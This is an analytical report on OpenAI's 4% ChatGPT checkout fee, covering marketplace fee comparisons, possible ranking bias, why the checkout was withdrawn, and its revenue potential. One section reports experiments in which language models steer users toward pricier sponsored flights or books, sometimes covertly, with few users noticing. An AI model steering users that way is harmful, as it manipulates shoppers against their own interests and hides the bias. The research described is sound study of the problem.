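Walmart's marketplace has a price list much like Amazon's. Walmart's *Pricing* lists a fee of 15% for most categories, with 5% on clothing up to $15 and 20% on the first $250 of a piece of jewelry. Walmart charges no monthly fee and lists no separate charge for processing. Some of its rates are lower than Amazon's, including 15% instead of 17% on clothing above $20. It charges 6% on personal computers, so the seller of a $1,000 laptop pays $60 there and would have paid $69.30 in ChatGPT.

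Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods whose sellers were the first in Instant Checkout, charges less than Amazon, but through several fees. Etsy's *Fees & Payments Policy* sets a fee of 6.5% of the price and shipping, plus $0.20 to list each item and a charge for card processing. Fit Small Business' *How Much Does TikTok Shop Take?* lists Etsy's processing charge as 3% plus $0.25, which brings the total on the $70 order to $7.10. Etsy also prohibits sellers from directing buyers to another website to complete a purchase, so its sellers have no equivalent of ChatGPT's free link.

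TikTok Shop was cheaper than ChatGPT once processing is included, contrary to The Information's comparison. Fit Small Business found in October 2025 that TikTok's standard US fee was 6%. Marketplace Pulse used 8% in January 2026, but that appears to have been an increase TikTok had announced and not yet made. *TikTok Shop Seller Fees 2026* (2026), a guide from the software seller OneCart, says TikTok's percentage includes processing. Fit Small Business also adds no processing charge for TikTok, although it does for Etsy. Selling through ChatGPT cost 6.9% plus $0.30 with processing, which is more than TikTok's 6% at any order size.

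beBOLD Digital's *TikTok Shop’s Reported 8% Referral Fee Puts New Pressure on Seller Margins* cites reports that TikTok raised its fee to 8% on 4 August 2026, though TikTok's public price list still showed 6% for most categories. If TikTok did charge 8%, ChatGPT's January price would have been lower than TikTok's for orders above about $27.

On top of TikTok's fee, many sellers pay a commission to affiliates, people who promote a product in their videos for a share of the resulting sales. Sellers choose the rate, typically 5–25% according to OneCart. With a 15% commission, a $70 sale on TikTok Shop would cost the seller $14.70 in total, nearly three times as much as in ChatGPT.

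### The price of an introduction

Affiliate commissions are a better comparison for part of what ChatGPT does, because affiliates also recommend products to people who may not have known about them. By that standard, 4% was low. Etsy, for example, advertises its sellers' products on search engines and social networks. Under its published terms, if a shopper clicks an ad and orders from the seller's shop within 30 days, the seller pays 12% or 15% of the order, up to $100, on top of Etsy's ordinary fees. Shops that have reached $10,000 in sales over a year cannot opt out.

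Pay-per-click advertising can cost merchants even more. If 2% of the people who click an ad buy something, the merchant pays for 50 clicks to get one order. OpenAI's fee on a $70 order was $2.80, which would cover 50 clicks only if each cost less than 6 cents.

But the free link weakens this comparison too. OpenAI charged nothing for sending a shopper to the merchant through the link, whereas under terms like Etsy's the merchant would have owed a fee on any resulting sale.

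Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who had defended the 4% as similar to a card processing charge, also described it as a toll on customers who arrive ready to buy. He cited Adobe data suggesting that shoppers arriving from AI assistants are about 30% more likely to buy. If 3 in every 100 ordinary visitors buy, about 4 in every 100 from an assistant would. It is reasonable to think merchants would pay extra for such visitors. Rolfe makes nearly the same argument in *Shopify introduces 4% Agentic Commerce fee* but uses the same Adobe figure, so the article adds little independent support.

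However, the Adobe figure does not justify the fee. Rolfe describes it as covering shoppers who had narrowed down their choices with an assistant before arriving at a merchant's product page, so it cannot show whether paying in the chat brought in more orders than a link.

Jones's comparison with card processing also depends on the country. Jones pointed out that European merchants pay roughly half as much as US merchants to accept cards. If OpenAI had charged the same 4% in Europe, the fee would have been about twice what merchants there usually pay for processing. Jones still expected many of them to pay it if the extra sales were large enough.

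### Free checkouts from Google and Microsoft

The checkouts in Google's and Microsoft's assistants were the closest comparison for a Shopify merchant, and they offered the same service for no extra fee. EMARKETER thought the price difference could help Google and Microsoft gain ground, particularly because Shopify would make products available in their checkouts by default.

A merchant could not simply move its ChatGPT customers to Google, though. Someone already asking ChatGPT about running shoes would either buy there, follow the link or leave. The free checkouts mattered more as evidence to merchants that an AI company could offer this service without taking a share of the sale, which made it harder for OpenAI to present 4% as the normal price.

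Few commentators expected Google and Microsoft to keep their checkouts free. Marketplace Pulse doubted they would and considered the free checkouts an attempt to win merchants early. In TechRadar's *What OpenAI's 4% checkout fee means for the future of commerce*, Sinclair predicted that Google would almost certainly add a fee once the checkout business had proved successful. Sinclair thought Google could afford to wait because its existing business was so profitable, while OpenAI was reportedly losing around $400 million a month and needed the revenue immediately.

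Jones drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in price, taking OpenAI's willingness to charge as a sign that it was confident in what it was selling. The fee alone doesn't show which of them was right, since a confident company and one short of money might both have charged 4%. But Sinclair's account does explain why Google and Microsoft, which had large profits from other products, charged nothing.

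Sinclair also argued that control over what people buy mattered more than the price. If shoppers came to rely on ChatGPT to choose for them, marketplaces such as Amazon would be left to fill the orders, and OpenAI would hold the more valuable position. That was a prediction, and in January shoppers still had to pick the product and confirm the purchase themselves. It also fits poorly with calling the fee a bargain, because a company that controlled which products shoppers bought could charge merchants far more than 4%.

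## Could the fee influence which products ChatGPT recommends?

The fee gave OpenAI a financial reason to recommend more expensive products and to favor merchants that used Instant Checkout. OpenAI said from the start that the fee did not affect its results, and no study has shown otherwise. But under OpenAI's published rules, using Instant Checkout counted in a merchant's favor when several merchants sold the same product. Outsiders also had almost no way to check how ChatGPT chose which products to recommend.

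### Choosing products and choosing sellers

At launch, OpenAI described ChatGPT's product results as "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". It said that the merchant's fee did not influence the results and that products with a "Buy" button got no preference over products without one.

That promise covered which products ChatGPT showed, such as three running shoes for someone with a $100 budget. When several stores sold the same shoe, OpenAI used a different rule to order the stores, based on availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether the merchant had Instant Checkout enabled. Jackson concluded that a store with Instant Checkout might appear above one without it.

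OpenAI said that considering in-chat checkout when ordering stores that sold the same product would "optimize the user experience", which is plausible, since paying in the chat takes fewer steps. Ranking products by fee would have been much worse for shoppers, because a $150 shoe that earned OpenAI more could have displaced a $90 one that suited the runner better. Under the published rule, the shopper saw the same shoe either way, and only the order of the stores changed. All Shopify merchants paid the same 4%, so none could get a higher place by offering OpenAI more.

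The rule still favored merchants who paid. If two stores sold the same shoe for $90 and differed only in that one had Instant Checkout, that store would come first. OpenAI would earn $3.60 if the shopper bought there and nothing if the shopper followed the other store's link. OpenAI didn't publish each factor's weight, so it is unclear whether the store with Instant Checkout could also have outranked one charging $85.

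This made it riskier for stores reselling well-known brands to decline the checkout and rely on the free link, because they could have ranked below competitors selling the same products. The risk didn't apply to stores that were the only sellers of their products.

The rule that counted Instant Checkout when ordering merchants was also short-lived. Before Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT mostly kept the merchant order it got from outside data providers and did not re-rank merchants by price or shipping. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists the same factors as the launch announcement except Instant Checkout. OpenAI probably removed that factor around 24 March 2026, when, TechInformed reports, it refocused shopping in ChatGPT on finding products. The order of merchants still matters because ChatGPT usually starts by showing the first listed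 merchant's price, which may not be the lowest.

### What the fee rewarded

OpenAI's expected income from showing someone a product was 4% of the price multiplied by the chance that the person would buy it in the chat. That is $0.16 for a $40 product with a 10% chance of purchase, and $0.192 for a $60 product with an 8% chance. The table shows the totals if ChatGPT shows each product to 1,000 people.

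| Product | Chance of purchase | Purchases | OpenAI's fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, sold in the chat | 10% | 100 | $160 |
| $60, sold in the chat | 8% | 80 | $192 |
| $40, sold only through a link | 10% | 100 | $0 |

A system tuned to maximize fee income would therefore show the $60 product, even though fewer people want it, unless the chance of a shopper buying it fell below about 6.7%, a third less than for the cheaper product. It would never choose the product sold only through a link, however well it suited the shopper.

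Returns would have reduced this incentive, because the fee was refundable. If 10 of the 100 people who bought the $40 product returned it, and 20 of the 80 who bought the $60 product did, OpenAI would earn $144 in fees from each product. OpenAI also had a longer-term reason to recommend well, since people who got bad advice might stop asking ChatGPT what to buy.

The example shows that OpenAI had an incentive, but not that it acted on it. A bias toward products with the checkout could also have arisen unintentionally. OpenAI could see every purchase completed in the chat, but it would not automatically learn of purchases on merchants' websites. If it had used completed purchases to judge which recommendations worked, products with a "Buy" button would have looked more successful than they were.

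### Commissions, advertising and subscriptions

OpenAI earns the 4% fee only when someone buys, and earns more when the product costs more, whereas it can earn money from advertising without a sale. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers in ChatGPT can pay per view or per click, and an auction that takes relevance into account chooses the ad. In this second-price auction, the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up.

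OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from answers. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and that advertisers cannot shape or rank them. The ads are labeled and usually appear below the response. By default, ChatGPT can't see which ads a user has been shown.

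This arrangement stops advertisers from buying a better place in an answer, but OpenAI could still earn more from ads if its unpaid recommendations were worse. If an answer already includes the right product with a free link, the shopper has less reason to click on an ad below it, and the merchant has less reason to buy one. Amazon's sellers are familiar with this problem. OpenAI's stated principles address this incentive only in general terms, by putting user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

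The fee was harder to separate from ChatGPT's answer than an ad, which sits outside the answer where users can recognize and ignore it. The "Buy" button was attached to a product that ChatGPT had recommended, so OpenAI could earn money from the recommendation itself. Shoppers had to trust that OpenAI kept the fee out of its ranking system.

Subscriptions create the least conflict of interest, because a subscriber pays the same amount whichever product ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI also has a reason to give good advice, so that the subscriber renews. The fee's incentive still applied to subscribers, though. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, but they could use Instant Checkout from the start, so OpenAI could earn a commission on their purchases.

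### Do language models follow commercial instructions?

Experiments show that a company could easily steer a chatbot's recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, as assistants on a flight-booking site. They used the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything, to suggest favoring certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

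Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 50% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests did not always help, and GPT-5.1 often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

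In the part of the experiment closest to OpenAI's fee, Wu and colleagues told the models that the company would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% of the price. The models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the price relative to the user's wealth. This suggests that only telling a model about a 4% fee would not reliably make it favor the sellers who pay it, whereas asking it to favor certain sellers often would. The evidence is limited, though, because some models already chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

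The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* with twelve models, ten of them new. Their first attempt found a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because a technical setting had prevented the grading model from finishing its work. After they corrected it, the ten new models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. Shoppers can also ask for a table first, although this probably works best when two products differ mainly in price.

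#### Do people notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that most people do not notice when a chatbot steers them. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

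| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

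The last column is an accuracy score, which is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22% of the people whose chatbot was openly persuasive reported any bias. The labels made promotion easier to spot, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

Putting the sponsored books first had much less effect than changing what the chatbots wrote about them. The chatbots also gave other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them, and both were more closely linked to people choosing sponsored books than praise was. A shopper looking for exaggerated claims about the sponsored product could easily miss this.

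The participants were not spending their own money, and people may be more careful when buying a laptop than when choosing a free e-book. But the results make OpenAI's evidence on trust less reassuring. The company said in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but trust could remain high even with steering if most people don't notice it. Returns might not reveal steering either, because the people steered in Salvi and colleagues' study were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead.

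Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's own shopping results, and neither found that OpenAI gives ChatGPT instructions like these.

### What could verify OpenAI's claim?

Asking ChatGPT for a few recommendations would prove very little, because its answers vary so much. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 117 real shopping questions three times each. On average, two answers to the same question shared about 18% of the products they named between them. Two answers that each named five products would therefore share one or two. The 18% figure slightly understates the agreement, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

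Researchers would also have to test the version of ChatGPT that shoppers use. Many studies instead send questions through the API, the connection that software developers use, because it is easier to control. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question both ways, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they cited.

Comparing merchants that used Instant Checkout with those that didn't would not have shown whether the fee influenced recommendations. Fradin, an OpenAI representative, told Fortune (2025) that merchants had to supply detailed, structured product data if they wanted ChatGPT to recommend their products. Merchants that joined the checkout may therefore have ranked higher because ChatGPT had better information about their products.

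Merchants could have tested this better by switching the checkout on and off at random while keeping the price and product data the same. The test should have used products that only one merchant sold, since OpenAI openly counted the checkout when ranking sellers of the same item. If such a product appeared in 30% of answers with the checkout off and 35% with it on, researchers would have needed roughly 1,400 answers in each condition to detect the difference reliably.

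Even a clear difference in recommendations could have reflected the convenience of the "Buy" button rather than the fee. The reported 30-day free trial could have helped separate the two, provided OpenAI earned nothing during it. When the trial ended, the button would have stayed the same, but OpenAI's income from each sale would have risen from nothing to 4%. A jump in recommendations at that point would have been strong evidence against OpenAI's claim.

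OpenAI holds the most direct evidence. An auditor with access to the ranking system could check whether it used the fee or the checkout setting, then rerun old requests without that information to see whether the products changed. The auditor would also need to read the system prompts and find out what OpenAI had trained the system to maximize, because the system can be biased even if the fee doesn't appear in the code.

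Merchants have no contractual right to such an audit. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in June for merchants who send it product data, it does not have to show any of their products and can remove them at its sole discretion.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The audits could test whether advertising now affects ChatGPT's answers. They are unlikely to show whether the 4% fee did, because Instant Checkout was available only in the United States and OpenAI had begun withdrawing it months before the designation.

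## Why did OpenAI withdraw the checkout, and what happened to the fee?

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026 mainly because few people bought anything through it, even from retailers that offered many products there. OpenAI had also connected no more than about 30 of the million Shopify merchants it had promised. The 4% fee probably had little to do with the decision. The fee applied only to payments inside the chat, so merchants stopped owing it once shoppers went back to paying on the merchants' own websites.

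### From delay to retreat

OpenAI was behind schedule before it withdrew the checkout. The Information reported that problems with product data had kept the checkout from most of the shops OpenAI had promised in September. One store might list a shoe's size as "10" and another as "US men's 10, wide", and ChatGPT has to match both to what the shopper asked for. OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were working on a standard way to describe products and share that data.

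On 10 February, two weeks after the fee took effect, The Information reported that OpenAI had not decided how to handle state sales taxes. US states set their own rates and rules, so a large seller has to work out the tax on each order and pay it to the right state. Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also reworking how it handled credit card data, which could have made it easier to use payment companies other than Stripe.

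The tax problem did not affect the merchants who owed the 4%. Etsy and Shopify already handled sales tax on their sellers' orders, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax*. But to expand beyond those platforms and sell more goods from big brands, OpenAI might have had to process more of each sale itself, build systems for collecting tax and hire people to run them.

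Shopify still expected thousands more merchants to be live on AI applications within weeks, its chief financial officer told a Morgan Stanley investor conference on 3 March (Reuters, *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*).

The next evening Daniel Danker, who runs AI products at Walmart, told the same conference that paying inside ChatGPT was "a very temporary moment in time". He said Walmart's customers would no longer see that checkout in a month. The transcript, Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), gives the session's start time as 6:20 p.m. in New York. Two hours later, The Information published its report that OpenAI was scaling the checkout back.

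An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change to The Information and said the company would focus on checkouts inside ChatGPT apps, which are retailers' own services that run in the chat. Walmart had evidently planned its exit before the news broke, but on 23 March The Information described PayPal and Etsy as in limbo after putting work into OpenAI's shopping plans.

OpenAI's retreat became public on 4 March, but it is unclear exactly when the last "Buy" button disappeared. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal to that day, for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But Danker spoke that evening of a checkout that shoppers could still see, and a week later OpenAI told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout "is moving to Apps".

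The apps had problems too. About 100 consumer companies had one by 11 March, according to The Information, but shoppers might not know the apps existed. To use an app, shoppers had to enable it and then call it up in the chat, for example by typing "@Instacart". Shopify had no plans to build an app.

OpenAI publicly explained the withdrawal on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to ...". Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products, and merchants that wanted a closer connection could still build an app. The post mentions neither weak sales nor the fee, and "flexibility" could cover almost any complaint a retailer might have had.

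### How many merchants had joined?

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told the conference on 3 March that only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools. That number most likely covered all the assistants Shopify worked with, not just ChatGPT. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* describes the dozen as selling through AI tools including ChatGPT and Google. Quartr's *Shopify (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), which draws on the transcript, gives the number in a passage about selling through Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot.

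Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* treats the dozen as a count for the ChatGPT checkout alone. Forrester took the figure from The Information's article, so its reading is weaker evidence than a summary of the session itself. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that closer to 30 merchants were live in ChatGPT and that the number was climbing.

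The two counts are inconsistent, because ChatGPT cannot have had more merchants than all the assistants combined. Finkelstein may have been speaking loosely, or Shopify may have included merchants who had signed up but weren't yet selling. Some merchants may also have left during February.

Both numbers are tiny. Thirty merchants are 0.003% of the million that OpenAI had promised. Shopify gave that count after 26 January, when most of its merchants were supposed to be able to start, so the wider opening had barely happened.

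Few merchants joined, largely because few were able to. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had to set up each retailer individually, and Finkelstein said the holdup was on the AI companies' side. The number of merchants that joined is therefore better evidence of how slowly OpenAI added stores than of how many wanted to join.

### Did people buy?

Walmart and Etsy had poor results even though they had plenty of products in the checkout. This suggests that the low sales were not due only to a shortage of merchants, which meant that a shopper asking about running shoes would rarely have seen a "Buy" button from a Shopify store.

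Walmart began selling about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*, a report on the results. Danker told Wired that the conversion rate, the share of visits or product views that end in a purchase, was only a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for those that required clicking through to Walmart's website.

Walmart compared two different selections of products rather than running a controlled experiment, so people may have wanted the second selection more. Shoppers who click a link may also be keener to buy than those who only see a button. If Walmart counted everyone who saw a "Buy" button but, for the links, only those who reached its website, part of the gap came from that difference. Walmart also had a reason to prefer its own checkout. Still, OpenAI had persuaded merchants that paying in the chat would make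 purchases more likely, and its largest retail partner found no such effect.

Etsy had been in the program longest, with millions of items on sale from the start. A spokesperson said the company had not seen a large volume of sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), but Etsy found ChatGPT useful for sending visitors to its sellers' products. Modern Retail published no sales figure, but Etsy had little reason to understate sales through a channel it had helped to launch.

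A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI staff had also realized people were researching products in ChatGPT but not using it to buy them. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it agrees with what Walmart and Etsy said publicly.

In March 2026 Forrester also surveyed online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used answer engines, its term for assistants such as ChatGPT. Completing a purchase was the least common use it asked about, while asking general questions and researching products were the two most common. The survey can't show that people disliked buying this way, because Instant Checkout was never available in Britain or Canada and most products in the United States didn't offer it.

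The few sales that did happen may have been valuable. Danker said the two things people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements, whereas searches in Walmart's own app led mostly to groceries such as bananas, bread and milk. Danker guessed that a typical supplement buyer had started by asking about something else, perhaps a new weight-loss drug, and learned that they needed more protein. If so, many of these sales were incremental, though a list of bestsellers can't show how many.

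### Why didn't shoppers use it?

Danker's explanation was that people didn't want to buy one item at a time. Walmart's customers add things to a cart over several days and order them together. If someone with milk and detergent in their cart bought protein powder in ChatGPT, the powder would be a second order. Danker said customers feared receiving "five boxes" when they wanted one. TechInformed noted that OpenAI had said at launch that carts with several items would follow, but Walmart's shoppers still had this complaint months later.

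Single-item orders are a convincing explanation for low sales at Walmart but a weaker one for Etsy, where sales were also low. Etsy's sellers run separate shops, so a customer who buys from five of them can expect five parcels anyway.

Habit and trust could explain both. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Search Engine Land, argued that people default to payment methods they already trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. Expedia's Clayton Nelson told Modern Retail that travelers preferred to book with a brand they trusted to help if something went wrong. Expedia would rather have direct bookings, but the concern is reasonable. If an order placed in ChatGPT went missing, the buyer had to contact a store whose website they might never have visited.

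Five months was a short time to test a new way of shopping. Etsy's spokesperson was not especially surprised by the low sales, because ChatGPT was still a new place to shop. The results show that people didn't take to this checkout in its first months, but not whether they would have avoided a better one, or the same one in 2028.

The checkout also did less than an ordinary online store. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the checkout would need live stock information, coupons, promotions, loyalty points, store pickup and a way to collect customer data. Modern Retail wrote in March that it "never got there". Some of these gaps gave shoppers a financial reason to leave the chat. If a store gives loyalty members 10% off, a member who buys a $100 pair of shoes in ChatGPT without the discount pays $10 more to save a few clicks.

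Stock information was a particular weakness. Forrester explains that ChatGPT usually had data only on what was for sale on a merchant's website, not on which stock the merchant had set aside for ChatGPT's shoppers. As a result, it sometimes showed items that had sold out, or exclusive products that the merchant never meant to sell through ChatGPT. The problem is worse for groceries. Instacart, which delivers from supermarkets, told Modern Retail that it sent ChatGPT users to its own website to pay because a grocery order depends on current stock, substitutions, dietary preferences and budget.

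Google was adding the missing features just as OpenAI withdrew its checkout. In March, Google gave its shopping service live product data, multi-item baskets and links to loyalty memberships, according to *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026), a summary of a CNBC report. So the features could be built, but it was too early to tell whether they would persuade people to pay in a chat.

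### What retailers wanted instead

Many retailers had reasons to take the checkout back even if shoppers had liked it. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a store wants the chance to show a customer its other products. He thinks a store that only fills orders placed elsewhere becomes a supplier of commodities. An Etsy spokesperson told CNBC that Instant Checkout mostly gave the company data on what happened after a purchase, while an app could provide information earlier, when people were still deciding.

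Walmart also had advertising revenue at stake. Brands pay Walmart to promote their products, and Walmart can sell that promotion because it chooses which products customers see and in what order. It couldn't sell promotion where ChatGPT made those choices. Walmart replaced the checkout with Sparky, its own shopping assistant, which would open inside ChatGPT when a shopper tapped a Walmart product. Danker told investors that Sparky would choose and rank products there just as it did in Walmart's app. Sparky would also have access to the customer's membership and existing cart, which solved the problem of the five boxes.

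Some retailers still wanted to sell inside AI chatbots. On the day OpenAI published its explanation, the clothing company Gap announced that people would be able to buy its products inside Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The cosmetics chain Sephora was launching a ChatGPT app and planned to add payment later.

Product data problems and the slow work of connecting stores explain why OpenAI had so few Shopify merchants, but not why so little sold at Walmart and Etsy. The most likely reasons for those low sales are shoppers' habits and the limited checkout. OpenAI could have added carts, coupons and loyalty points to Instant Checkout, but it would have had to rebuild, for every retailer, what each already had on its own website. Large retailers such as Walmart also didn't want OpenAI to run that part of the sale.

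### Was the fee to blame?

Merchants had complained about the fee from the start. OpenAI withdrew the checkout just over five weeks after the fee took effect, so the complaints and the withdrawal may be connected.

But the fee can't explain why shoppers didn't buy, because merchants paid it. A person looking at a $100 pair of shoes in ChatGPT had no reason to know that OpenAI would receive $4.

Lost sales would have cost merchants far more than the fee. Suppose a store earns $30 on a $100 order before paying OpenAI. If Walmart's result applied to it in full, shoppers who would have placed 300 orders through the link would have placed only 100 in the chat.

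| | Orders | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Paying on the store's website | 300 | $9,000 |
| Paying in the chat, no fee | 100 | $3,000 |
| Paying in the chat, 4% fee | 100 | $2,600 |

The store would be $6,400 worse off in the chat, and only $400 of that would be the fee. The example is extreme, because Walmart's figure probably overstates how many sales the button lost. But even if paying in the chat reduced orders only from 120 to 100, the lost orders would cost the store $600, which is still more than the fee.

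OpenAI's decision to withdraw the checkout also suggests that the 4% fee wasn't what kept merchants out. If it had been, the obvious remedy would have been to lower or suspend the fee, especially as Google and Microsoft charged nothing extra. None of the companies that explained their decisions to Modern Retail blamed the fee, although some may have had private terms with OpenAI that they couldn't discuss.

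The slow start of the free checkouts is weak evidence about whether the 4% fee deterred merchants. If Finkelstein's dozen covered every assistant, hardly any Shopify merchants were selling through Google or Microsoft either, even though those checkouts were free. But Finkelstein blamed the AI companies for the delay, and if merchants couldn't yet join a free checkout, their absence doesn't show whether they would have refused one that charged 4%.

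Gap's decision to sell inside Gemini doesn't settle the matter either. Google charged Shopify merchants no extra fee, but it was also adding shopping baskets and links to loyalty programs, which ChatGPT lacked, and Gap may have had separate terms with Google.

The fee could have done more damage than this by driving merchants away. If Shopify's two counts are both accurate, the number of merchants fell from nearly 30 in early February to about a dozen in early March, around the time the first free trials would have ended. Merchants leaving rather than starting to pay would explain that fall. However, no merchant has described doing so, and the counts probably measured different things. Testing this explanation would require Shopify's records of which merchants turned the checkout off and when.

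The fee might later have deterred merchants with thin margins, once OpenAI could add stores quickly, but OpenAI withdrew the checkout before most of them could choose whether to use it.

### What became of the 4%?

Reports on the late-March relaunch disagree about the fee. Parameter reported, citing Shopify, that merchants would pay nothing beyond their existing processing rates. The Keyword reported that merchants paid OpenAI 4% on sales completed through ChatGPT's checkout, on top of Shopify's usual charges.

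Parameter's account is very likely right, because shoppers now paid on the merchant's own website, where the fee had never applied. The Keyword seems to have repeated the old fee for a checkout that Shopify merchants no longer had.

The new arrangement was easy to mistake for the old one, especially on a phone. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a video that Finkelstein posted on 24 March, in which a browser window slides up inside the ChatGPT app. The shopper stays in the app, but the page in that window belongs to the merchant. Parameter reproduced a social media post telling merchants that every Shopify store now had "native checkout inside ChatGPT". This was wrong, because shoppers were checking out on the merchant's own page, and merchants owed the fee only on native checkout sales.

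The 4% fee doesn't appear to have moved to ChatGPT apps either. Forrester found that apps could technically accept payments, but most merchants with apps seemed to send customers to their own websites to pay. Walmart's app used Walmart's payment system.

Shopify's terms of 6 October 2026 still contain the general fee clause, so it could legally charge such a fee again. But Shopify lists separate contracts for individual assistants with Google, Microsoft and Meta, and none with OpenAI. The lack of one is consistent with ChatGPT now sending shoppers to the merchant's own checkout. It isn't proof by itself, because the terms don't require a separate contract for every assistant, and the public can't see the admin pages where Shopify lists its fees.

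OpenAI may not have meant the withdrawal to be permanent. According to Forrester, OpenAI's statement to The Information in early March included the word "temporary". The 24 March post, though, contains no date or plan for bringing back the original checkout.

Few merchants can have paid the 4% fee for long. If the reported 30-day trial existed, even a store that made its first sale on 26 January would have paid for only a week before the retreat became public on 4 March. If the checkout stayed open until the relaunch on 24 March, that store would have paid for less than four weeks. A store that made its first sale in the second week of February would still have been in its trial on 4 March.

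## How much could the fee have earned OpenAI?

If ChatGPT had sold as much as Marketplace Pulse estimated it could, the 4% fee would have earned OpenAI about $218 million a year. OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 was running at about $50 billion a year, so the fee would have added roughly 0.4%. The checkout OpenAI actually ran could have earned far less, because it worked only in the United States and few products had a "Buy" button.

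### What OpenAI expected

Altman suggested a commission on shopping in March 2025, ten months before the 4% rate became public. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer argued that a consumer service with billions of users would need advertising. Altman replied, "I kind of just don't like ads that much." He preferred "like a 2% affiliate fee or something" on products that people found and bought through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks.

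Altman's 2% affiliate fee could have earned OpenAI more than the 4% checkout fee. Affiliate fees normally cover shoppers who follow a link and pay on the merchant's website, where the 4% never applied. At Walmart, the conversion rate was three times as high through links as in the chat. At that ratio, 100 chat orders of $70 would earn OpenAI $280 at 4%, while 300 orders of the same size through links would earn $420 at 2%. The affiliate fee would earn more whenever links brought in more than twice as many orders as the chat.

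By the summer OpenAI was planning a checkout instead. The Financial Times reported on 16 July 2025 that merchants who sold through it would pay a commission, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Piece of ChatGPT-Driven eCommerce Sales*. The Information reported that OpenAI and partners including Shopify were already pitching early versions of the checkout to brands.

In October, after the checkout launched, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* pointed out that some social networks had dropped similar checkouts because fewer people completed their purchases. Altman thought OpenAI's version was better for both shoppers and merchants, but added that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned". When the interviewer called affiliate revenue a clear win, Altman agreed.

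Altman didn't expect commissions to become OpenAI's main business. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded on 17 October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how commissions on hotel bookings could pay for making the model smarter. Altman was certain that bookings were not OpenAI's best way to make money, and expected more from using its models to make scientific discoveries.

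### What it told investors

OpenAI gave investors much larger forecasts, but the published ones combine shopping with advertising, so they don't show how much it expected from commissions alone.

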